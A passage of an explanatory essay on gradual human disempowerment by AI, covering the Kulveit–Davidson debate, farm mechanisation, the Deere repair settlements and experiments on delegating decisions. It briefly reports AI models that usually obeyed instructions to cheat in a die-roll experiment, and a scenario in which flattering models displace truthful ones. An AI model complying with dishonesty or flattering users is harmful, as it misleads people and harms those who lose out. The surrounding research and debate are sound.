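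Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if machines can write, share and consume ideas. The paper's example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, later models learned from those accounts, and even another company's model could imitate it after a few lines of prompting. This shows that machines can help a cultural pattern persist, though this one did little harm.

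Davidson expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have the money, because they will choose what to watch and read, and when somebody falls for harmful content, others will see the results and avoid it. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want in the first place, so whoever produces most of it influences their choices. Neither side measured these effects.

Davidson also asked why the economy, state and culture would not reinforce each other in a good direction, given that they start out serving people fairly well. Feedback between them can amplify either a loss or a gain. The argument therefore depends heavily on a large first loss, most likely the loss of wages.

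### Would the people in charge lose control too?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence in this way, but doubts that those at the top would. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is aligned and truthful, it will warn them when they are about to lose power, and they will have strong reasons to act on the warning and perhaps to seek agreements with their rivals. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

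Kulveit answered that people at the top often have formal authority without real authority. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution rather than the person who heads it. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and citizens and other officials would resist. If it served the state in general, no particular person would direct it, and officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. Davidson asked why an AI aligned with the state would not pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people.

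Another participant in the debate pointed out a further problem with the comparison to kings. Their loss of power resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual one. Charles I of England was executed after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

Companies offer a better comparison. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The directors keep the right to overrule the AI but seldom use it, because the losses are so large. A warning would not help them much, since they already know what is happening. Leaders can also ignore good advice, as many do today. Some might even knowingly trade away the distant future for a century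 of wealth and power.

Davidson tried to build a more persuasive version of the thesis by imagining a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering models that tell unwelcome truths. Voters and officials adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who object are too few to matter. Davidson found this "more convincing than I expected" but still considered misaligned AI and human power grabs more serious dangers.

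Davidson's preferred forecast is hardly reassuring for most people. Citizens who can no longer influence the government have lost control, whether a machine or a small elite has gained it. The main difference is that an elite could still decide to return some control.

Davidson also argues that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, with help from powerful AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the process will damage people's ability to respond. Voters can correct a mistake only if officials can still carry out the correction, which depends partly on the skills those officials have kept.

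### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of influence "relative disempowerment" if people stay well off and "absolute disempowerment" if they struggle to meet even basic needs.

Both sides use the English aristocracy as an example. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that aristocrats had land and political power at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance to entrepreneurs. Owning capital therefore does not guarantee lasting power when technology changes quickly. Others reply that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and that many other people gained a great deal. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, but neither side gave figures.

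An example with invented numbers shows how wealth and influence can separate. Suppose the economy's owners reinvest 99% of their returns on average, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. A family that reinvests a share s of its returns, and earns m times the average rate of return, multiplies its wealth by

10,000^(s × m ÷ 0.99).

| Share of returns the family reinvests | Family's rate of return | Growth in the family's wealth | Share of the economy it keeps, relative to its original share |
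|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Average | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | Average | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 95% | A fifth below average | 1,200-fold | 12% |
| 95% | Half the average | 83-fold | 0.8% |

A family that spends 5% of its returns loses less than a third of its share over this expansion, so competition alone would displace thrifty human owners very slowly. Earning a lower rate of return would reduce their share much more. One reply to Davidson pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in the leading private AI companies at the time. But such rules restrict AIs at least as much as people, so they would mainly help the few humans who do have access.

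The family is much richer in every row if prices stay the same. But if the price of land rises in step with the economy, the family in the third row can buy only 12% as much land as it could at the start. A relative loss can therefore become an absolute one when people and machines compete for something scarce. Duvenaud expects that human lives may improve for a long time before land or energy becomes scarce enough for this to happen.

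A family that already owns its home does not have to buy land at the new price, and it is safe as long as the law protects its property and it can pay its taxes. People who expect a good outcome point out that retirees already live comfortably without working, and that the law protects individuals from a society far stronger than they are. But the people who uphold those laws generally want the same protection for themselves. The entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocrats also needed clean water, food and secure property. Machines that run the economy may not need clean water or food, and Duvenaud fears they could come to regard an acre of land for a few humans as a waste. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small share, since supporting them would be cheap.

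Some people would accept a loss of human influence even in the long run. If AIs have experiences and interests of their own, their gains may count morally, as the gains of ordinary people did when the aristocracy declined. Duvenaud would rather people keep control and then decide whether to create such a future. This disagreement is about values, so more evidence about jobs or wages would not settle it.

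### Can people hold back, and should they?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that full automation will happen whatever people prefer, and that people should welcome it. These claims need separate evidence, because whether restraint is possible is a different question from whether it is desirable.

In support of the first, they point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Isolated civilisations also developed similar technologies, such as irrigation and writing. So if one inventor holds back, another will probably develop the technology instead.

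Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have held back some technologies, but argue that this works only when a good substitute exists or the advantages take a long time to arrive. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. Human cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so its absence is weak evidence that societies can hold back a technology with quick gains. Automation offers quick gains that tools that only assist people cannot match. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

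Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people have more choice than this. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Governments and investors supported renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, as it now can. Drago also objects that no evidence could refute the theory. If a society gives up a technology, believers can say it was not decisive enough, and if a technology arrives late, they can say it was inevitable.

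Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one firm's refusal to build something will rarely prevent it, but much weaker evidence that societies cannot choose how to use what they build. Restraint failed to prevent nuclear weapons, but most countries never acquired them, and no state used one in war in the eighty years after 1945. Human control depends largely on restraint in how machines are used, since a society can have a capable machine without letting it make every decision. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

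They welcome automation because it could bring great abundance, relief from chronic pain, and cures that extend billions of lives. These benefits deserve serious weight. If automation brought an important cure ten years sooner, delaying automation would mean that people who could not wait would die. But the essay does not explain how people without wages would get their share of the benefits, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would.

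Someone can accept either claim without the other, thinking that restraint is wise but impossible, or possible but unwise. Davidson leans towards the second view where AI is well aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a better decision-maker take over could be a grave mistake. If automation is inevitable, working to speed it up changes only when it arrives, so the case for doing so must rest entirely on the claim that sooner is better.

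Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up. In its launch announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *You Better Mechanize*, the company promised training data and simulated workplaces to enable "the full automation of the economy". Fortune reported that the launch angered some advocates of AI safety, partly because Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects. The founders' essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have a commercial interest in persuading people that automation is both certain and good, though that does not make their evidence wrong.

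### Where ownership and law would have to fail

The biscuit makers' game shows how firms can hand over more control than they would jointly choose, but not that owners and governments would be unable to overrule them. Society would lose control only if people could no longer direct automated institutions through either ownership or law.

Ownership could fail in this way if the AI is misaligned, if shareholders cannot tell what their company is doing, or if overruling the machine always costs them too much. Law could fail if regulators cannot follow the firms' dealings, or if a government that no longer needs its citizens stops listening to them.

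| | Law still carries citizens' wishes | Law no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners can steer their firms** | Owners and citizens share control | A small group of owners keeps control and most people lose it |
| **Owners cannot steer their firms** | Citizens can still tax, restrict or close the firms | People in general lose control |

Critch's story ends in the bottom right of this table, and Davidson's main worry is the top right. Competition between firms can push society towards either outcome by making oversight expensive and giving firms a reason to lobby against rules. But shareholders who want their dividends and voters who can still change the law are obstacles to both outcomes.

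## What mechanised farming shows and where the comparison fails

American farmers handed most of their heavy work to machines in about fifty years, while keeping their property and their votes. In 1900, 41% of American workers had jobs in agriculture, and by 2000 fewer than 2% did, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, a US Department of Agriculture history (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005).

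The shift from draft animals to tractors was just as large. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count 26.7 million horses and mules on farms at the peak in 1918 and about 3 million in 1960. By then farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
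| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

The tractor was only one reason why farms needed fewer people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it saved at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year. That was the work of about 1.7 million people, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. They deliberately kept the estimate low by not counting faster harvesting after 1944. The tractor also freed land. In 1915, farmers used 79 million acres of cropland to feed their own horses and mules, and by 1960 nearly all of that land could grow fibre or food for people instead.

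### Why it took fifty years

Ford began mass-producing tractors in 1917, yet only one farm in seven had a tractor in 1930. The early machines could plough, harrow and drive other equipment by a belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which could do this, went on sale in 1924. The older type fell from 92% of tractor sales in 1925 to 4% in 1940. Gross, an economist who studied this period, argues that the spread of a technology depends on how many uses it has as well as how many users. Farmers delegated one task at a time and kept horses for the rest. In 1940, four in five farms with a tractor still had horses or mules, but by 1954 only about one in three did.

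Tractors were also expensive, and a large farm could spread the cost over more acres. Olmstead and Rhode found that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8%. Small farmers probably found it harder to borrow as well. Some spread the cost by ploughing their neighbours' fields for a fee. Others bought or rented more land, so tractors in turn made farms bigger. In one study of North and South Dakota, 44% of adopters enlarged their farms, by an average of 139 acres.

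Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, doubt that these obstacles are needed to explain the delay. In their model, farmers rent whichever mix of land, labour, horses and tractors is most profitable each year. Horses took more labour to work than tractors did, so the choice depended heavily on wages. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. Tractors also improved, and an index of their quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. With both changes included, the model closely matches the actual spread of tractors. If wages are held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and if quality is held constant, it predicts far too few.

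By this account, farmers who kept their horses in 1930 did so because the machines were not yet worth their cost, not because the farmers were stubborn or short of credit. Firms that now refuse to let AI agents buy on their own could likewise be waiting for agents that are worth the cost. Their reluctance is weak evidence of what they will do when the agents improve or the wages of purchasing staff rise.

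The two studies differ on how much the price of horses mattered. The real price of a horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and Olmstead and Rhode argue that cheaper horses and feed kept farming with horses competitive for a while. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, the price of horses hardly matters because it was a small part of the cost of farming with them.

### The technology treadmill

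In *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane used the idea of a technology treadmill to explain why farmers kept buying better technology without growing richer.

Suppose a bushel of wheat sells for 10 and costs 9 to grow. A tractor cuts the cost to 6. The first farmer to buy one grows too little to affect the price, so earns 4 a bushel instead of 1. Other farmers notice and buy tractors too. Together they grow more wheat, and the price falls to 7.

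| | Price | Profit with a tractor | Profit without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tractors | 10 | – | 1 |
| One farmer has adopted | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Most have adopted | 7 | 1 | −2 |

Consumers now pay 3 less per bushel, so they get the whole saving. Farmers with tractors earn 1, as they did before, and those without must adopt them or quit. Everyone who still farms needs a tractor, because going back to horses would mean making a loss.

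Buying a tractor improves a farmer's result by 3 a bushel, whether the farmer buys first or last. The first buyer's profit rises from 1 to 4, while the last buyer turns a loss of 2 into a profit of 1. The two purchases look equally sensible from outside, although the first farmer buys to earn more and the last buys to stop losing money.

The farmers in this example end up earning 1, as they did at the start, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They would be if the price fell to 6.5, because each would then earn only 0.5 but still do better with a tractor than without. Cochrane thought farm prices tended to fall steeply because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. If selling 4% more wheat takes a 16% cut in price, farmers as a group receive about 13% less money.

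### How well the treadmill fits

Farms did merge as the account predicts. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without the tractor, the United States would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960. They also judge, without measuring the effect, that the land no longer needed for horses "almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices" between the wars. There were other reasons for prices to fall, such as the recovery of European farming after the First World War.

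Rising wages may instead explain why farmers bought tractors. If better-paid jobs drew workers off the land, farmers needed tractors to replace them, whatever their neighbours did. Manuelli and Seshadri reproduce the spread of tractors in a model where farmers simply respond to prices. But they use actual crop prices, so if tractors had pushed those prices down, the effect would already be in the figures. They also assume that world markets largely set crop prices. To the extent that this is right, American farmers could keep their gains until farmers abroad mechanised too, and the treadmill turned more slowly than Cochrane's account implies.

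Farmers without tractors also had some protection, because cheaper horses and feed lowered their costs. If the cost of growing a bushel of wheat with horses fell from 9 to 8, they would lose 1 a bushel instead of 2, and might hold on until they retired. And not everyone had to buy a machine. About a quarter of farms in both 1940 and 1954 had neither a tractor nor a working animal, and Olmstead and Rhode think many of them hired contractors.

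From the 1930s, the government also propped up farm prices. If it had kept wheat at 8, adopters would have earned 2 a bushel and consumers would have gained only 2. Farmers would then have competed for more land, and some of the extra profit would have gone to landowners. Historical Statistics of the United States notes that both farm incomes and land prices came to depend on subsidies.

The farmers who stayed did not remain poor either. Bruce Gardner's history *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century* (2002) shows that the average income of farm households, once far below that of other households, had caught up by the end of the century, partly because many family members took jobs off the farm. But this average covers only households that kept farming, so it does not show what happened to those who sold up.

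The treadmill also varied in speed, because farmers face less pressure to adopt when no new machine arrives. Pardey and Alston (2024) found that farm productivity surged in the middle of the century and then slowed substantially. They suggest that a large cluster of inventions had already had its effect and that the restructuring of farming was largely complete by 1980.

Cochrane's account is most convincing on who gained in the end. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that families spent about 43% of their budgets on food in 1901 and 13% a century later. Much of the drop came from rising incomes, and tractors were only one of many improvements in farming, but consumers, including most former farm families, plainly gained a great deal. Anyone who objects to mechanisation because farmers became dependent has to weigh that against cheaper food for everybody and an end to much exhausting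 work.

### What farmers gave up with the horse

Farmers could breed their own horses and grow the feed, but they had to buy tractors and fuel from companies. The Horse Association of America blamed this loss of self-sufficiency for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s.

Olmstead and Rhode found that farmers spent $2.2 billion on tractors in 1955, about 6% of all their production and living expenses. Half of that went to fuel and lubrication. They call this a modest price for the freedom and productivity that farmers gained. Many farmers who used horses had also had to buy animals and feed from others. The tractor also made farmers less dependent in one important way, because they could get urgent work done without finding hired hands.

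Spending is a poor measure of dependence, though. A farm that spends 3% of its budget on fuel still stops if the fuel does not arrive. A better measure is whether the farmer can switch to another supplier, and farmers came to have fewer to choose from. There were 186 tractor makers in 1921. Ford cut the price of its tractor from $625 to $395 in January 1922, and about two-thirds of the manufacturers left the business between 1921 and 1924. By 1929, eight or so makers of full ranges of farm equipment had 96% of the market, and International Harvester alone had 60%. In the slump that followed, these makers barely lowered their prices, although farm wages halved.

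Seed followed a similar course. Farmers used to keep part of each harvest to plant the next year. Hybrid maize yields more, but its offspring yield less, so farmers who switched to it had to buy new seed every season. They switched willingly and quickly. In the regions that the economist Zvi Griliches studied, adoption rose from 10% to 90% of its final level in 4 to 12 years. Patents later placed legal limits on saving seed. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer could not grow further crops from patented soybeans without the patent holder's permission.

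### Who may repair a John Deere

Software has created a newer form of dependence, and a series of lawsuits has put a dollar figure on part of its cost. Small computers control the engine and other parts of a modern tractor. A mechanic may need a software tool to find a fault or to make the tractor accept a replacement part. In their complaint against Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere equipment, the Minnesota Attorney General (2025) and the other plaintiffs said that only Deere knew enough to build a tool for every repair. Deere gave the full version, Service ADVISOR, only to its authorised dealers, while farmers could buy a version that could not do every repair.

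The farmer in this position owns the tractor and decides where it goes, but cannot always fix it when it fails. Being able to fix it is part of human control, and here that ability has passed to the supplier, who controls the software.

Farmers sued Deere in 2022. An economist working for them estimated that Deere's customers had overpaid for repairs by between $190 million and $387.3 million since 2018 (Neeley, 2026, *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M*). More than 200,000 farmers were affected, so even the higher figure comes to less than $2,000 each over several years. The estimate leaves out losses from waiting for a dealer, which could be much larger if a harvester breaks down in the week when the crop is ready.

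The campaign group U.S. PIRG gives far higher estimates for all brands, with $1.2 billion a year in excess repair costs and $3 billion in lost working time. FERN, a food and farming news organisation, reported that the $3 billion figure extrapolates from a survey of 53 farmers, so it deserves little weight. The $1.2 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the economist's work. Deere has 53% of the American market for large tractors, according to Kushen, also writing for the campaign. Its share of the $1.2 billion would be over $600 million a year, roughly ten times the economist's highest estimate.

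Some farmers avoided the problem by refusing the new machines. Voice of Muscatine's *National Farmers Union study underscores farmers’ desire for right to repair reform* (2022) reported that 77% of farmers in a survey had chosen older equipment because of the software restrictions. Older equipment lets farmers keep control, but the supply of old tractors is limited and their price rises as more farmers want them.

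In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Illinois and Minnesota accused Deere of monopolising repairs, and three more states joined the case the next month. Deere promised to defend itself "vigorously", according to DTN's *John Deere Fires Back at FTC Lawsuit* (2025). In April 2026, it agreed to pay the farmers $99 million and to provide repair tools for ten years. Deere (2026) stressed that the agreement involved "no finding of wrongdoing".

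The FTC announced its own settlement on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair tools that its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. The tools will let them clear fault codes, reprogram parts and restart a machine that its emissions controls have shut down. Deere must also share any new tool once more than half of its American dealers have it, which stops it from using the next software update to reserve tools for dealers again. It will pay $1 million towards the states' costs and again admits no wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026).

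The order becomes binding when the judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July 2026. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the court can extend the order by at least four years if Deere breaks it. The farmers' settlement has preliminary approval, with a final hearing due on 19 January 2027. One former lead plaintiff considers the compensation inadequate and has objected, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

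Farmers have so far made limited use of the repair access they won. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a Wired report that Deere's repair service for customers had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. Farmers don't need to repair their tractors every day, so this figure doesn't prove that the service failed, but the report also found that many customers had not heard of it.

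The dispute is encouraging evidence that people can recover lost control through the law, but conditions were favourable. Farmers knew what they had lost, and the one company that held it could return it by granting access to software. Farmers and local mechanics also still knew how to repair machines, a skill that a court order could not have restored if they had lost it. Even so, about four years passed between the farmers' lawsuits and the settlements.

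### Why horses lost their work and most people did not

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might make workers unnecessary, as tractors had made horses. The comparison is useful because horses lost nearly all their work even though they were stronger and better bred than ever.

Farmers kept horses for their pulling power, which tractors supplied at a lower cost. A horse needed the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and once its work was worth less than its keep, no cut in its price could make it worth keeping. As Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. Comparative advantage does not prevent a wage from falling below the cost of upkeep.

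Horses also had little other work to move to, because cars and lorries had already taken over in the cities, where the number of horses fell from about 3.5 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Horse numbers on farms then shrank mostly because breeders stopped replacing old animals. Olmstead and Rhode use the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one, which they call "Dobbin's q". The number of foals fell as this ratio fell. Many farmers were fond of their old horses and kept them after buying a tractor.

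People whose farm work was taken over by tractors had advantages that horses lacked. Those who left farming found work in factories, shops and offices, where they used abilities that tractors did not have. They could move without an owner's permission, and their children could train for other jobs. Many farmers also owned the machine that replaced their labour, so they received its earnings.

The change was still harsh for people with little property or power. In *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, Heinicke and Grove describe how the mechanical cotton picker spread across the American South after 1949. By 1970, most of the region's rural workforce had gone, and African Americans in particular had left the cotton fields. For most of those years, southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, so the people most affected by the machines had little influence over the government's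 response.

Economists disagree about whether AI will leave people as many alternatives as mechanised farming did. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), argue that people differ from horses because they have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. If the economy keeps creating such tasks, employment and wages can hold up despite rapid automation. The tractor, for example, created work for mechanics, engineers and fuel suppliers.

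Kulveit and colleagues warn that an AI might also learn the new tasks that displaced workers take up. In the model Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh present in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks that only people can do, but they can collapse if machines can eventually do them all. The history of farming does not show which outcome to expect, because no earlier machine could learn most of the jobs that displaced workers moved into, such as bookkeeping.

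Speed also matters. Over fifty years, a farm could shed workers largely because older people retired and younger ones chose other careers. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final spread. If AI agents spread as fast as hybrid maize did, many people would have to change occupation mid-career. They would also need other jobs to move into. Farm wages halved in the early 1930s, when jobs were scarce in the cities too.

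### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

A biscuit maker that adopts an AI purchasing agent may face the same cost pressure as a wheat farmer. It will also depend on the agent's vendor, perhaps more than a tractor owner depends on the manufacturer. An old tractor still works if its maker goes out of business, but an agent that runs on a vendor's computers stops when the vendor withdraws it. The vendor can also change the agent's behaviour overnight.

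Lost skill is another similarity. By 1960, few young farmers had learned to work a team of horses, and most of the horses were gone. Rebuilding the herd from the remaining 3 million working animals to its earlier 20.7 million would have taken about 20 years if it grew by 10% a year, and feeding it would have required tens of millions of acres. Farming was therefore locked in to tractors long before repair software existed.

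But this lock-in took little control from the farmer, who still chose the crop. Checking a tractor's work also takes almost no effort, because anyone can see whether a field has been ploughed. The farming equivalent of an AI purchasing agent would be a machine that picked the crop, bought the seed and signed the contract with the mill. A farmer who relied on it for twenty years might no longer know whether it had chosen well. The history of the tractor is therefore good evidence about handing over labour, but much weaker evidence about handing over judgement.

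The other large difference is political. Farmers became a tiny part of the workforce but kept enough influence to protect subsidies that governments had introduced as emergency measures. This counts against the simplest version of the gradual disempowerment argument, in which people lose political power once the economy no longer needs their work. Farmers kept theirs partly because they still owned land, voted and belonged to organisations that could lobby for them.

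The workers who left farming were also still needed elsewhere in the economy. Mechanised farming therefore doesn't show what happens in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which a whole population is no longer needed.

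## What experiments and surveys find about giving up control

Researchers have tested how people behave when they can hand over decisions as well as labour. These experiments usually involve small sums and last about an hour.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured how much money people give up to have their earnings depend on themselves. Participants could bet that they would answer one quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer another correctly. They also estimated how likely each answer was to be right, so the researchers could tell when someone chose the bet they thought was worse. Given these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of expected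 earnings.

A working paper with the same title, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes an earlier version of the study, which had 108 participants, mostly students, and produced somewhat different figures. People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time. Overconfidence alone would have raised this to 56.3%, but the actual figure was 59.9%. About two-thirds of the excess over half came from overconfidence and one-third from a wish for control. Participants rarely paid for control when they thought one answer was much more likely to be right than the other.

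The students also differed a great deal. By a cautious measure, 45 of the 69 who chose consistently paid nothing for control, 6 paid to avoid it, and the other 18 gave up an average of about $3 to keep it on a bet with an expected value of around $8. If business owners vary as much as these students did, those who don't mind delegating will adopt machines first, and the other owners will have to compete with them.

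*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) directly studied how much people value the right to decide. In the experiment, a principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to an agent. Each principal first named the lowest effort from the agent that would make delegating acceptable. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it were equally attractive, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Principals later put a cash value on the same two gambles with no decision attached. On average, they valued the gamble from delegating about 17% more, which means they had required a better gamble before they would give up the decision.

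So a machine may have to do noticeably better than its user before the user wants to delegate. But competition can take away the freedom to refuse. Suppose a biscuit maker earns $3 on every $100 of sales. An AI purchasing agent would save it $2, but choosing the suppliers personally is worth $5 to the owner, who turns the agent down. Rivals adopt the agents, which later improve enough to save $4, and competition cuts the price of the same biscuits from $100 to $96. The rivals still earn $3, while the owner now loses $1. The owner would still rather give up $4 than lose control, but the firm cannot run at a loss for long. Participants in the quiz experiment did not face this problem, because they kept a fee of at least $5 however badly their bets turned out.

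### When the delegate is an AI

The delegates in those experiments were people. In the negotiation study *Choose Your Agent*, some participants let an AI bargain for them, and the study also compared this with weaker forms of help. Its 243 participants played in groups of three. Each had chips of several colours, and a colour could be worth more to one player than to another, so trading could make both sides better off. Players took turns proposing a swap, for nine turns in all, and the other two could accept or decline.

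Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. As an adviser, the AI suggested a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the player's own plan, and as a delegate, it moved without asking. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

When the researchers asked participants which kind of help they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Many who preferred the adviser said they liked staying in control. But they gave up nothing by choosing it, so their answers don't show how much they value control. The researchers also deliberately did not tell participants that the AI bargained better than people usually do. Some may have rejected the delegate because they doubted its ability, and might delegate after seeing its record. Overconfidence does not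 seem to explain why some participants wanted no AI, since that group had reported the least confidence in their own play.

Groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to a delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 0.6 more for the adviser and 2.6 more for the coach. The evidence for even the delegate's advantage is weak. If delegates had no effect, a difference at least that big would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for the three comparisons. The groups without AI also played earlier, so other differences between the players could have affected the result.

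*Choose Your Agent* attributes the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People with an adviser changed or ignored good suggestions, often choosing smaller, safer swaps instead, whereas the delegate's offers went straight to the other players. The study's figures for accepted trades only partly fit this explanation.

| Kind of help | Average gain from a trade the AI helped propose | Average gain from a trade a player proposed alone | Total gain per game |
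|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 3.20 (158 trades) | 2.68 (157 trades) | 11.7 |
| Coach | 2.90 (157 trades) | 2.75 (200 trades) | 13.0 |
| Delegate | 3.29 (160 trades) | 3.11 (186 trades) | 13.9 |

Trades that began with the adviser's help were nearly as good as the delegate's and almost as numerous. Players sent 71% of the adviser's proposals unchanged, and their edits to the rest seem to have done little harm. Nearly 90% of the gap between adviser and delegate games came from trades that players proposed alone, which were better and more numerous when a delegate was available.

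Why this happened is unclear. Players may have learned from the delegate's bolder offers, or the best bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves in those games. The second explanation weakens the evidence that delegating benefited other players. People who never used the delegate to make offers earned more than the groups without AI, but those who ignored the adviser did not, although the adviser produced about as many good trade offers as the delegate. Waiting for the AI also took about 10 of the 60 seconds in a turn, which left people with an adviser or coach less time to think.

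The study is therefore poor evidence that people must give up their veto to benefit from AI. If anything, groups with access to a delegate did slightly better than simulated groups of only AI players, which achieved 59.5% of the possible gain. The study proposes a "veto window" as a compromise, in which the AI acts unless its user objects within a set time. A purchasing manager could use one too, but it would protect her only if she read the proposals.

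### Why delegates can make groups kinder or less honest

In other experiments, handing over a decision has helped people to cooperate. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2021), people played a game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, players kept what they had left; otherwise they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

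If each player gives 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. But each player would like the others to pay, and a player who sees someone else holding back may get angry and stop giving.

Some participants chose a simple program to play all ten rounds for them. Groups made up of these programs reached the target more often than groups of people playing for themselves. Simple programs were enough because they helped mainly by holding players to a plan. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and programs. Participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people, so they may be reluctant to use programs that would help them.

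Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that delegating a task to a machine can make people less honest. Their experiments involved more than 8,000 people, many of whom had to report die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% asked for full honesty.

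With the dial, people could profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They did not always ask the AI to cheat more than they asked people to, but the AI models usually obeyed instructions to cheat fully, while most human agents refused. Specific warnings against cheating made the models comply less often but seldom stopped them completely. Newer models may refuse more often.

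Delegating put some distance between people and the act in both the fund game and the die-roll task, so the results conflict less than they seem to. That distance stopped people in the fund game from giving in to anger or temptation mid-game, and it spared people in the die-roll task the discomfort of lying.

The experiments also differ in who can object. A chip trade needs another player's consent, and a player who helps the common fund reach its target protects their own money too. In the die-roll task, the extra pay came from the researchers, who could not refuse it. Machines that pursue their users' aims more fully should therefore do the most harm when the people who lose out have no say. A supplier can reject a bad offer from the biscuit maker's purchasing agent, but other firms have no say when the biscuit maker stops training buyers.

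Researchers do not yet know which effect will be more common outside the laboratory. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, co-written by members of both the fund-game and die-roll teams, lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Real delegation also lasts years, which gives people time to discover cheating, punish it or get used to it.

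### Better practice scores, worse exam results

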